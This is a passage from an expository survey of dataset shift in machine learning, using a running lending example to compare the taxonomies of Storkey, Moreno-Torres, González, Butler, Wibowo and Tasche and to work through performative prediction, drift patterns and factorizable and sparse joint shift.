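where the sum runs over the sources and only P(k) changes. If the lender recorded each applicant's work, it would see a covariate shift. Without that record, it sees a higher default rate for the same kind of file, which is concept shift. Butler and colleagues use the name "confounder shift" for the case where the hidden factor influences both the covariates and the label, as unsteady work may do here.

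### New instruments and new definitions

The way people are measured can change even if the people themselves don't. In what Storkey calls domain shift, the true state of a case, x0, keeps its relation to the label, but the model receives only a measurement of that state, x = f(x0), and f changes.

For example, suppose the credit bureau raises the number of past accounts that a file needs to count as thick. A tenth of all applicants move from thick to thin, and 20% of them will default. They are riskier than the average thick-file applicant but safer than the average thin-file one, so the default rate falls in both groups, from 10% to 7.5% among thick files and from 40% to about 37% among thin files. Yet 25% of all applicants still default. Cancer researchers know this as the Will Rogers phenomenon. More sensitive tests move patients from one disease stage to another, so survival can appear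 to improve at every stage without any change in anyone's health.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* lists several hardware and software faults as causes of covariate shift, including blurred cameras and a module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. The unit mismatch doesn't fit the paper's definition of covariate shift, which requires P(y|x) to stay constant. A reading of 30 means a warm day in Celsius and frost in Fahrenheit, so a model that predicts icy roads from the reading would need a different rule for each unit.

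The right way to correct dataset shift depends on its cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently there and reweight the training data to match, which barely helps. They then discover that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would produce different data in each. The right correction is to calibrate the measurements.

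Some apparent changes in the environment are caused by faults in the software that processes the data. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that predicts which customers will leave. If its software misreads the raw logs and undercounts customers' activity, customers will appear to have lost interest. Repairing the software would be better than retraining the model on those data.

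The definition of the label can also change. In 2016, the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction. A patient could have sepsis under one definition but not the other, so a model trained on the old labels predicts sepsis as it used to be defined. The standard list of diagnosis codes had no code for COVID-19 until April 2020. Butler and colleagues note that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on those records could not have predicted the new label, because no training case had it.

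### People who adapt to the model

In spam filtering, fraud detection and network security, some of the people who produce the data want the model to fail. A spammer decides to send spam and then chooses the words, so spam filtering is a Y→X problem. When spammers change their wording, P(x|y) changes for spam but stays much the same for ordinary email. Spammers can also send more messages, which changes P(y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues conclude that an adversary can introduce any type of shift. Unlike a recession or a change of season, an adversary targets the model's weaknesses. If a filter relies heavily on a few words, for example, spammers have a reason to avoid them.

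People can have the same effect without intending to deceive. Suppose applicants learn that the lender prefers thick files, and half of those with thin files open a few accounts they don't need. Suppose also that those who do so are no more or less likely to repay than those who don't. The share of thin files falls from 50% to 25%, and the default rate among thick files doubles from 10% to 20%. No one has become more likely to default, but a thick file is now weaker evidence that an applicant will repay. The study of such responses is called strategic classification.

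### Models that change what they predict

A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when decisions based on it influence what it predicts. Its example is a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank still observes an outcome it can learn from, which it would not if it refused the loan, but the higher rate has helped to cause that outcome.

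Suppose the original default rates of 40% for thin files and 10% for thick files applied when everyone paid the same interest. The lender now charges more for higher predicted risk, and the extra interest raises the true default rate by one fifth of the predicted rate. The lender predicts that 40% of thin files will default, and 48% do. It retrains on these outcomes and predicts 48%, but 49.6% default. With more retraining, the predicted and true rates both approach 50%, because 40% plus a fifth of 50% is 50%. For thick files, they approach 12.5%.

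Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ. They call the model performatively stable if no other model would do better on D(θ). The lender's final model is stable in this sense, and its predictions are accurate when checked against outcomes. But the lender's pricing has raised the overall default rate from 25% to about 31%.

A stable model is not always the one with the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues define performative risk as a model's expected loss on the distribution it produces:

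PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its covariates and label, and the loss is squared error. For thick-file applicants, the stable prediction of 12.5% has an expected loss of about 0.109. Predicting 0% has an expected loss of 0.100, because these applicants then pay no extra interest and 10% of them default. The 0% prediction is false, but it has a lower loss because it leads to fewer defaults, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

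Retraining doesn't always settle down as it did for this lender. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a version in which the average outcome is

E[Y|X] = α f*(X) + β h(X)

where f* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, h is the prediction in use, and β is the strength of the feedback. For the lender, β is 0.2. With squared error, ordinary retraining converges from any starting point only if β lies between −1 and 1. Positive values describe self-fulfilling predictions, as when people click on whatever a website ranks highly. Negative values describe self-negating ones, as when drivers crowd onto the route that an app recommends. Medical warnings are often meant to be self-negating, because a warning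 that leads to successful treatment prevents the illness it predicted.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of when it is used. This excludes changes unrelated to the model, such as a recession. Hardt also considers environments that change on their own. In his idealised setting, three successive models are enough to calculate β exactly if the environment changes only in response to the model. If it also drifts, the calculation requires further assumptions about the drift. A lender whose default rates rose after a price change and during a downturn would likewise need further assumptions to separate the two effects.

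### The size, speed and path of a change

Researchers long described change over time as "gradual" or "abrupt", among other terms, without agreeing on what the terms meant. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, replaced these descriptions with measurements based on a distance between the distributions at two times. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between its start and its end, and its duration is the time between them. Path length is the sum of the distances over many small steps from start to end, and rate is how fast the distribution is changing at a given moment.

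One common distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the cells of two tables:

½ Σ |P_t(x,y) − P_u(x,y)|

For the three shifted lending populations in the first section, the distance from the training population is 0.30 under covariate shift, 0.25 under prior probability shift and 0.10 under concept shift. The lender's estimates for both types of file remain correct under covariate shift, the largest change, but both are wrong under concept shift, the smallest. The magnitude of a shift can therefore be a poor guide to how much worse the model will perform.

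Path length can capture changes that magnitude doesn't. If students raise the share of thin files from 50% to 80% every summer and the share returns to 50% by winter, the magnitude from one January to the next is zero, but the path length is 0.60, with 0.30 in each direction.

Webb, Hyde and colleagues then define the familiar patterns in these terms:

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
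| Abrupt | The change is over almost at once | A stock market crash |
| Extended | The change takes longer than some chosen limit | A recession |
| Blip | A new distribution appears briefly | Online sales on Cyber Monday |
| Gradual | No short period contains a large change | A neighbourhood's population slowly ageing |
| Incremental | Each step leads away from the old distribution and towards the new one | Card fraud as customers receive cards with chips |
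| Probabilistic | Old and new distributions alternate, with the new one increasingly common | Engineers switching between an old sensor and its replacement during tests |
| Recurring | An earlier distribution returns | Someone using a phone app differently at home and at work |
| Cyclical | Several distributions return in a fixed order | The weather over the seasons |

The patterns overlap, since card fraud probably changes both gradually and incrementally. The user must also choose the limits between patterns, because an abrupt change may take minutes in share prices but a year in a population. Probabilistic drift has the same form as a changing mix of two hidden sources in which the new source's share rises from 0 to 1.

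Real data can show several patterns at once. Webb, Lee and colleagues examined half-hourly records of the Australian electricity market from May 1996 to December 1998. For each day, they compared the previous 30 days with the next 30. The distribution of the covariates changed sharply around 2 May 1997, when a trial of a national market allowed sales between states. Before that date, the price and demand recorded for Victoria never varied. Actual demand can't have been constant for a year, so part of this abrupt drift was presumably a change in what the dataset recorded.

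The same researchers found a weekly cycle in airline data. Flights changed considerably from Friday to Saturday and again from Saturday to Sunday, but little between weekdays. When they compared whole weeks, the first two were almost the same. The amount of drift they measured therefore depended on whether they compared days or weeks.

### Real and virtual drift

Work on changing data streams often distinguishes real concept drift, a change in P(y|x), from virtual concept drift, a change in P(x). Only real drift changes what the model is supposed to learn. Prior probability shift normally counts as real drift, because it changes P(y|x) as well as P(y).

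Webb, Hyde and colleagues prefer the names "class drift" and "covariate drift", and add "pure" when only one of the two occurs. They reject Moreno-Torres and colleagues' requirement that each type belong to one causal direction, arguing that in many real tasks some covariates cause the label, some result from it and others share a cause with it. This objection is reasonable, and lending is a good example of such a task.

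Real drift may affect only some cases. If criminals invent a new type of fraud, the probability of fraud changes for transactions that resemble it and stays the same for the rest. Webb and colleagues call this subconcept drift. It may barely change a model's average accuracy.

Virtual drift can be harmful. If the lender's estimate for thin files came from a few records and is inaccurate, the error costs the lender more when thin files rise from 50% to 80% of applicants.

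### Measured decline over time

A model's score can fall because the model is out of date or because the later cases are harder to predict. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which studies clinical models, separates the two causes by testing an old model and a current one on the same year's data. It compares their AUCs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The paper measures ageing as the difference between the two AUCs divided by the amount by which the current model's AUC exceeds 0.5. If the current model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, this is 0.03 divided by 0.30, or 10%.

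*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested an unchanged fraud detector on four successive periods. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The steepest decline came between the second and third periods, when the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. But the best retrained model's score also fell, from 0.30 in the first period to 0.22 in the last, so its lead over the unchanged detector only went from 0.03 to 0.02. Most of the decline therefore seems to have come from fraud being harder to detect in the later periods, and little of it from the detector's age.

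*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested three credit models on later loans. The models ranked borrowers about as well as they had on loans from the original setting, with a slightly higher AUC. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was worse by 0.047 to 0.049. The researchers relate the worse Brier score to a higher default rate among the later loans and do not treat it as separate evidence that the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default had changed.

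The lending example supports their caution. Under the covariate shift in the first section, the lender's estimates of 40% and 10% remain exactly right, but its Brier score rises from 0.165 to 0.210. The score rises only because more applicants have thin files, and those applicants' outcomes are less certain.

Language models raise a similar problem because their training data end at a cutoff date. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on puzzles written by people. All nine did worse on puzzles posted after their cutoffs than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 66.7% to 60.7%, and Grok 4.7 fell from 56.5% to 32.0%. Only 56 puzzles came from after the cutoffs, and only the three largest declines were more than twice their standard error. The newer puzzles may also be harder, or the models may have seen some of the older ones during training, which would have inflated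 their scores on those puzzles.

The form of the question matters too. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight models on questions made from research papers spanning 26 months. Scores did not decline after the cutoff when a language model wrote the questions, but they did decline on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers.

Evidence of ageing is easier to interpret when the questions concern new facts. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models' accuracy was fairly stable on notable world events from 2015 to 2022, then dropped on those from 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' training cutoffs. Most models also refused to answer more often. The answer to an existing question can also change, as in medicine. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested eight language models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed as evidence accumulated. The models often gave the outdated answer,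 which the older literature in their training data had supported.

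## How the published taxonomies divide dataset shift

For years, researchers used the vocabulary of dataset shift inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that several required P(y|x) to stay fixed. But Nitesh Chawla, a co-author, had earlier helped define covariate shift as a change in P(y|x). Dataset shift itself had also gone by names such as "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points".

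Taxonomies that use the same names may still divide dataset shift differently. Some sort shifts by which distribution changed, and others by what caused the change. The same event can therefore have a different label in each taxonomy, and both labels can be correct.

### Types and causes in one list

Storkey's 2009 chapter lists six kinds of dataset shift:

| Kind | Meaning | What the name describes |
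|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | Only the distribution of covariates changes | Type |
| Prior probability shift | Only the distribution of labels changes | Type |
| Sample selection bias | Some process kept certain cases out of the training data | Cause |
| Imbalanced data | The developer discarded common cases on purpose | Cause |
| Domain shift | The way of measuring or describing cases changes | Cause |
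| Source component shift | Hidden sources contribute in new proportions | Cause |

Because the list mixes types of shift with causes, one event can fit several categories. The lender's rebalanced training set, for example, counts as imbalanced data, sample selection bias and prior probability shift. A recession that makes the same applicants riskier has no obvious place on the list. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that the 2009 book did not mention concept shift.

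They put causes in a separate list and derived their types from the causal direction of the problem and the part of the distribution that changed:

| What changes | X→Y problem | Y→X problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only the distribution of the cause | Covariate shift | Prior probability shift |
| Only the relation of effect to cause | Concept shift | Concept shift |
| Both | No name | No name |

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also separates the reasons for shift from its types, but lists four reasons and only two types. The reasons are biased selection, a changed environment, a changed way of measuring or describing cases, and the appearance of classes that weren't in the training data. The types are covariate shift and "semantic shift", which the paper defines as any change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) changes too. Every shift belongs to exactly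 one of these types, because a joint distribution can't change unless P(x) or P(y|x) does.

This neat division groups together problems that need different remedies. An epidemic changes P(y|x), so it counts as semantic shift, as does Tamang and colleagues' example of a classifier for dogs and cats that encounters a fox. A doctor who knows the new rate of a disease can correct a diagnostic model with Bayes' rule, but no similar calculation would help the classifier, because it has no label for foxes.

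### Splitting covariate shift

González and colleagues study quantification, which means estimating the share of each class in a group rather than labelling its members. A lender doing this would want to know the overall default rate among its new applicants. The usual definition of covariate shift doesn't specify whether that rate changes, so González and colleagues distinguish a "pure" version, in which P(y) stays fixed, from a "mixed" one, in which it changes. They also distinguish global from local covariate shift. Their scheme specifies what happens to all four distributions:

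| Type | Covariates | Labels | Covariates given label | Label given covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability shift | Change | Change | Fixed | Changes |
| Global pure covariate shift | Change | Fixed | Change | Fixed |
| Global mixed covariate shift | Change | Change | Change | Fixed |
| Local covariate shift | Change | Change | Change | Fixed, or nearly so |
| Concept shift | Fixed | Change | Change | Changes |

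The lending example can't show pure covariate shift, because any change in the share of thin files also changes the overall default rate. Pure covariate shift would be possible with three grades of file, with default rates of 40%, 25% and 10%. If their shares changed from 25%, 50% and 25% to 40%, 20% and 40%, the extra risky applicants and the extra safe ones would offset each other. The overall rate would still be 25%, so a lender that needed only this figure could keep using the old one.

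González and colleagues give a damaged sensor, or a camera in new lighting, as an example of pure covariate shift, which requires P(y|x) to stay the same. Such a fault doesn't change P(y), but it usually changes P(y|x), as the mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit did in the previous section.

In the local version, one hidden subgroup of a class becomes more common. González and colleagues give the example of plankton, which researchers count by photographing seawater samples. The researchers group species into broader classes, and a class may become more common because one of its species has multiplied. This closely resembles Storkey's source component shift, with species as the hidden sources.

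The assumption that P(y|x) hardly changes is safe only if the growing subgroup looks different from members of other classes. Thin-file defaulters are a subgroup of defaulters, but their files look the same as those of thin-file repayers. If the number of thin-file defaulters doubled while the other three groups stayed the same size, the default rate for thin files would rise from 40% to 57%.

The scheme also leaves out some shifts. In the first section's example of concept shift, the default rates for thin and thick files moved in opposite directions and the overall rate stayed at 25%. This example fits none of the five rows because González and colleagues assume that P(y) changes under concept shift.

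### Dividing shifts by their source

Butler and colleagues group shifts in health data by their source. Population-level shifts are changes in the patients themselves, such as their age or how ill they are. A second group covers changes in how institutions select, treat and measure patients. For example, a model might learn from body mass index measured in a clinic and then receive patients' own reports of their height and weight. Definition-level shifts are changes in what the recorded categories mean, as when new criteria for sepsis replace old ones.

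Butler and colleagues intend the groups to help find sources of variation and don't claim they are exhaustive or separate. Barriers that keep some people away from hospitals, for example, appear in both of the first two groups. The definition-level group includes language models that learned from Western medical data and fail when patients elsewhere describe their symptoms in local terms. However, the definition of the illness may be the same everywhere, with only the patients' words for it differing.

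Butler and colleagues also draw shifts on causal diagrams. Circles stand for variables, arrows run from causes to effects, and a square stands for whatever differs between environments. An arrow points from the square to each variable that the difference directly affects. In one example, the criteria for lung cancer screening become wider, so doctors find some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight. The diagram therefore has a single arrow from the screening policy to weight loss. Wider screening would presumably also lead to more diagnoses, which would require a second arrow.

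Castro and colleagues (2020) likewise classify shifts in medical imaging by causal diagram, and Butler and colleagues cite their work as an inspiration. Causal diagrams can distinguish shifts of the same statistical type. For example, Butler and colleagues present several diagrams that all produce covariate shift.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate what changes from when it changes. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each step there is a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r. Their joint distribution is

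p(s,o,a,s′,r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s′|s,a) p(r|s,a,s′)

The taxonomy classifies a shift by which component changes and when. The components are where the agent starts, what it observes in a given state, how its hardware and software carry out what it has learned, what effects its actions have, and which rewards it receives. The change may come between training and use, during continuing use, or both.

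Wibowo and colleagues count a difference in the data as a shift only if one of these components has changed. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent sees a different scene each time, but there is no shift until the rule changes. They also don't count it as a shift if the agent's training data merely lacked examples of some situations.

They define shift over the whole joint distribution because a shift may not be visible in the observations alone. In their example, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7. Later, that probability falls to 0.3 and the agent's camera is mirrored. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, although both the starting distribution and the camera have changed.

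The taxonomy is meant to limit claims about robustness. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods depended on which component changed, and that no method was best in every case. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in the observation mechanism or in how the agent's policy was carried out.

### Five cases compared

The schemes place the same five cases as follows:

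| Case | Storkey | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | González and colleagues | Butler and colleagues | Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected loan applicants | Sample selection bias, or covariate shift if the file alone decided approval | Cause: selection. Type: depends on how the lender chose | Mixed covariate shift if the file alone decided approval | Selection | No shift |
| A new scanner | Domain shift | Cause: environment. Type: concept shift | Pure covariate shift | Observation | Observation mechanism |
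| An epidemic | Prior probability shift | Cause: environment. Type: prior probability shift | Prior probability shift | Population | Initial state |
| A rebalanced training set | Imbalanced data | Cause: selection. Type: prior probability shift, in Y→X problems | Prior probability shift | Selection | No shift |
| A redefined diagnosis | No obvious place | Cause: environment. Type: concept shift, if the diagnosis stays equally common | Concept shift | Definition | Reward mechanism |

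Some of these placements come from the papers' own examples, and others follow from their definitions. Wibowo and colleagues don't discuss lenders or hospitals, so the last column applies their definitions by analogy. It treats approving a loan as an action, each new patient as a new starting state, and a correct diagnosis as a source of reward.

The schemes that name statistical types classify the epidemic the same way but the scanner differently. This difference could matter to a hospital, because staff who read that a new scanner causes covariate shift might try reweighting, which barely helped with the sepsis model in the previous section. The names "domain shift" and "observation" point more directly to calibrating the scanner.

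The two "no shift" entries come from a stricter definition of change. When a lender refuses everyone with little credit history, borrowers behave as they did before, so Wibowo and colleagues would say that the lender has a gap in its data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues compare only the training and target distributions, which differ in this case. Both positions are internally consistent, but under the stricter one, sample selection bias does not cause shift.

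### An inconsistency over prior probability shift

As the first section noted, the closing summary of Moreno-Torres and colleagues' paper wrongly defines prior probability shift as keeping P(y|x) fixed, which would make it a special case of covariate shift.

It would also leave real prior probability shift without a name. In the first section's example, the overall default rate rose to 50%, while the share of thin files stayed the same among defaulters and stayed the same among repayers. The summary's definitions put this change in a leftover category called "dataset shift", although the paper's first definition uses that term for any difference between the training and target distributions. The change doesn't count as covariate shift or prior probability shift because the default rate for thin files rose from 40% to 67%, and it doesn't count as concept shift because the overall share of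 thin files also changed.

The summary also changes the meaning of concept shift in Y→X problems by requiring P(x), rather than P(y), to stay fixed. A new scanner that makes all images darker changes P(x) but not P(y), so it would be concept shift under the formal definition but not under the summary.

González and colleagues make a similar mistake in an example, although they go on to explain that prior probability shift does change P(y|x). In the example, a model learns to read the handwritten digits 0 to 9 and then receives only zeros and ones. They write that P(y|x) is the same in both sets because the relation between digits and their appearance hasn't changed. But a mark that could be a 1 or a 7 among decimal digits must be a 1 among binary digits, so the probability of the label "1" given that mark is higher in the second set, even though the label means the same thing. The mistake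 may recur because people confuse a label's meaning with its probability.

### Should covariate shift require a causal direction?

Moreno-Torres and colleagues state that covariate shift occurs "only" in X→Y problems. One advantage of this rule is that it gives a single name to degenerate cases that would otherwise count as both covariate shift and prior probability shift. González and colleagues resolve the same overlap by requiring P(x|y) to change under covariate shift.

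The rule also gives people a reason to expect P(y|x) to stay fixed the next time the covariates change, whereas a statistical label describes only the two populations being compared.

Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, points out that someone with no labels from the target population can't know in advance whether covariate shift or prior probability shift has occurred, though the two assumptions tend to give conspicuously different estimates. He cites causal direction as one basis for choosing between them.

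A disadvantage of dividing shift by causal direction is that the direction can be debatable. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit card fraud as a typical X→Y problem because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. One could also argue that a thief makes unusual purchases because the card is stolen, which would make it a Y→X problem, and a shift in the same data would then need a different name.

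The rule also excludes some simple shifts. Suppose half of a population has a cough. Of the people with a cough, 40% have an infection, compared with 10% of the rest. The infection causes the cough, so this is a Y→X problem. A clinic sees everyone with a cough but only a quarter of everyone else, so 80% of its patients have a cough, while the infection rates in the two groups are still 40% and 10%. The first section's example of covariate shift uses the same numbers for a different subject.

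Under the rule, however, the clinic's patients don't count as an example of it. The overall infection rate has risen from 25% to 34%, and the share of infected people who cough has risen from 80% to 94%. Both P(y) and P(x|y) have changed, so the case is among the unnamed combinations that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve. Yet a model that learned the rates of 40% and 10% from the whole population would need no correction at the clinic.

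Rebalancing causes a similar problem in the other direction. If fraud detection is an X→Y problem, discarding two thirds of the legitimate transactions can't count as prior probability shift. It changes both P(x) and P(y|x), so it is also one of the supposedly impossible cases, even though a developer who knows what share was discarded can undo the effect exactly. It seems better to define the types by the distributions alone, as Kouw and Loog do, and to state any causal assumption separately.

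### Factorizable joint shift

Some shifts combine covariate shift and prior probability shift in an orderly way. Tasche analyses one such type, factorizable joint shift, which He and colleagues had proposed. It is easiest to describe with the importance weight, the ratio of the target probability of a case to its training probability. Under factorizable joint shift, this ratio is a function of the covariates times a function of the label:

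P_te(x,y) / P_tr(x,y) = u(x) v(y)

If v is constant, the weight depends only on x, so defaulters and repayers with the same file have the same weight. P(y|x) therefore stays fixed, and the result is covariate shift. If u is constant, the result is prior probability shift. If both vary, P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x) can all change.

Tasche also examines which selection probabilities would produce this type of shift. By the selection formula in the second section, the weight equals P(s=1)/P(s=1|x,y), so it factors into u(x)v(y) exactly when the selection probability is a function of x times a function of y.

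For example, suppose a flood destroys a random half of the lender's thin files, and an unrelated computer fault deletes a random half of all defaulters' records. Both losses affect thin-file defaulters, so only a quarter of their records survive. Half survive for thin-file repayers and thick-file defaulters, and all survive for thick-file repayers. The default rate in the remaining data is 25% for thin files and about 5% for thick ones, compared with true rates of 40% and 10%.

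This selection is MNAR, since it depends on both the file and the outcome, but it preserves the ratio between the odds of default for thin and thick files. After selection, the odds are 1 to 3 for thin files and 1 to 18 for thick ones, a ratio of six. In the population, they were 2 to 3 and 1 to 9, also a ratio of six. With two kinds of file and two outcomes, a shift is factorizable exactly when this odds ratio stays the same, provided every group is present in both populations. The ratio is also six in the first section's examples of covariate shift and prior probability shift, but only about 1.7 in its example of concept shift. It is three in the archive that lost half of its thin-file defaulters and nothing else, so the MNAR selection in that example wasn't factorizable.

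*Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2023) gives the general version, in which the ratio of P(x|y) between two classes may change, but only by the same factor for every x.

He et al. described factorizable joint shift as a case where the biases from the data and from the label are statistically independent. Tasche argues that this kind of shift has little to do with independence and compares it to separation of variables, a technique for solving differential equations by writing a function of two variables as a product of two simpler functions.

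He and colleagues also proposed a method for estimating the weights from unlabelled target data, which seemed to spare users the choice between assuming covariate shift and assuming prior probability shift. Tasche shows that such data don't determine the answer without further assumptions. Suppose the lender has trained on the original population and then finds that 60% of its new applicants have thin files, up from 50%. It doesn't yet know who will default. All of the following are factorizable joint shifts that fit what it has seen:

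| Possible shift | Default rate overall | Thin files | Thick files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 28% | 40% | 10% |
| A mixture of the two | 40% | 55% | 17% |
| Prior probability shift | 50% | 67% | 25% |

Tasche proves that the training distribution, the target distribution of covariates and the share of each class in the target are enough to describe the shift completely. The lender lacks only the last, the new default rate, which is what it most wants to know.

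González and colleagues seem to have produced this type of shift in an experiment meant to simulate global covariate shift. They varied the proportions of book and electronics reviews from Amazon. They also set the share of positive reviews to 25%, 50% or 75%, independently in training and test data but equally for both categories. When that share rises from 25% to 75%, a book review with the same wording is more likely to be positive, so P(y|x) changes and the shift isn't covariate shift. If a review's words reveal its category, the weight is the product of one number for the category and another for the label, which makes the shift factorizable.

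### Sparse joint shift

Chen and colleagues proposed sparse joint shift for problems with several covariates. It allows the label and a few covariates to change together in any way, while the remaining covariates keep the same distribution once the label and the shifted covariates are known. If x_S stands for the shifted covariates and x_R for the rest, then

P_tr(x_R | x_S, y) = P_te(x_R | x_S, y)

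Suppose the lender also records whether applicants rent their homes. Among those with thin files, 70% of defaulters and 40% of repayers rent. Under sparse joint shift with the file as the shifted covariate, the shares of the four groups in the original lending table can change in any way, including the change in the concept shift example. But 70% of thin-file defaulters and 40% of thin-file repayers will still rent, and the rates for thick files will also stay the same.

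The lender can use these stable rates to detect a change in risk before anyone has defaulted. In the training data, 52% of thin-file applicants rented. If 55% of the new ones do, their default rate d must satisfy

0.70 d + 0.40 (1 − d) = 0.55

which gives d = 50%, up from 40%. Tasche derives conditions under which sparse joint shift can be identified, and describes the result as a generalisation of a standard method for estimating class shares under prior probability shift. The calculation would fail if defaulters and repayers with thin files rented at the same rate. It would also give a wrong answer if a rise in house prices had led more people of both kinds to rent.

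Kouw and Loog are right that adapting to arbitrary concept shift requires labels from the target population. Sparse joint shift makes these labels unnecessary here only by assuming that the link between renting and default has stayed the same within each type of file.

How much the definition assumes depends on which covariates may shift. If none may, it is the same as prior probability shift, and if all may, every shift satisfies it. Tasche proves that a shift which is sparse for one set of covariates is also sparse for any larger set containing it. A cautious lender could therefore add covariates to the shifted set until the assumption seemed safe, but each addition would leave fewer stable covariates for calculating the new default rate. Tasche also found inconsistencies in the algorithms Chen and colleagues proposed for estimating the weights that could hamper the search for the best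 solution.

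## Where the two causes overlap, and when data can tell them apart

Sample selection bias and a non-stationary environment can produce the same data, as in the first section's example of the clerk and the students. Someone who has only a lender's old records and data on its new applicants often can't tell which one caused the shift, however many cases there are. To tell them apart, they need either facts about how the lender collected the data, or observations from several environments and some assumptions about how environments change.

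### Which shifts selection can produce

Selection can make a group more common in the training data only by leaving out other cases, which limits how much more common the group can become. By the selection formula, the ratio of a case's training probability to its target probability is P(s=1|x,y) / P(s=1). The top of this fraction can't exceed 1, so

P_tr(x,y) / P_te(x,y) ≤ 1 / P(s=1)

If an archive holds half of all records, no group can be more than twice as common in the archive as in the population.

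The converse is also true. Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number M, and someone keeps each case in the target population with probability

P(s=1|x,y) = P_tr(x,y) / [M P_te(x,y)]

This always lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying it by P_te(x,y) and adding up over all cases gives 1/M, the share of the population that the rule keeps, because the training probabilities add up to 1. By the selection formula, the distribution of the kept cases is then

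P_te(x,y) × P_tr(x,y) / [M P_te(x,y)] ÷ (1/M) = P_tr(x,y)

So selection from the target population can produce a training distribution exactly when the ratio has an upper limit.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the same condition and credit it to the 2009 volume. Their verbal explanation is weaker than their formula because it requires only that every case in the training data could also occur in the target population. That requirement is enough for a table with a few cells, but not for continuous covariates.

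In the lending table, the ratio has an upper limit unless some group in the training data has vanished from the target population. Every shift in the first section could therefore have come from selection. This includes the concept shift:

| | Training share | Target share | Ratio | Records the rule keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, default | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 100% |
| Thin, repaid | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 64% |
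| Thick, default | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 38% |
| Thick, repaid | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.13 | 84% |

A clerk who kept these shares of the new population's records would get the old population's table. It is hard to imagine a reason to do this, but nothing in the two distributions rules it out.

### Shifts that selection cannot produce

The condition fails if the training data include cases that no longer occur. If the lender used to finance boats and has stopped, no sample of its current applicants will contain a boat loan.

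It can also fail when every value remains possible. Suppose a covariate follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 in the training data, and one with mean 0 and variance 1 in the target population. The ratio of the two densities is

exp(x − ½)

which grows without limit as x rises. High values are rare in both distributions, but they become so much rarer in the target that no selection rule could supply enough of them.

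Selection can turn a normal distribution with variance 4 into one with the same mean and variance 1. If the mean is 0, the ratio of the narrower density to the wider one is 2 exp(−3x²/8), which never exceeds 2, so a rule that favours cases near the middle and keeps half of the population can produce the narrower distribution. The reverse is impossible because the narrower distribution has too few cases in its tails to select from.

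These impossibilities are hard to confirm with real data. For the two distributions with different means, a selection rule could keep every case above 4 and each other case with probability exp(x − 4). This rule keeps about 3% of the target population, and the result differs from the required training distribution by only about 3 cases in 10,000. A sample of a few thousand wouldn't reveal the difference.

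The same condition explains why selection on x is a special case of covariate shift. Any shift it causes is covariate shift (see the second section), but the definition of covariate shift doesn't limit how much P(x) may change. If P(y|x) is the same in both populations, the shift between the two normal distributions with different means is a covariate shift that selection can't produce.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues conclude that any technique for correcting covariate shift should also correct selection on x. The exception is censorship, which leaves no cases to reweight for some values of x.

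Sample selection can explain a shift only if every case possible in training is also possible in the target population. Moreno-Torres and colleagues state this condition correctly but reverse it when they explain their figure. Reweighting requires the converse, that every case possible in the target population is also possible in training, because an importance weight divides by the training probability. Tasche (2023) makes this assumption in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*.

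### Two histories with the same data

The lender that lost half of its records of thin-file defaulters lost a tenth of all its records. Thin files make up 4/9 of the remaining records, and 25% of the thin-file borrowers in those records defaulted.

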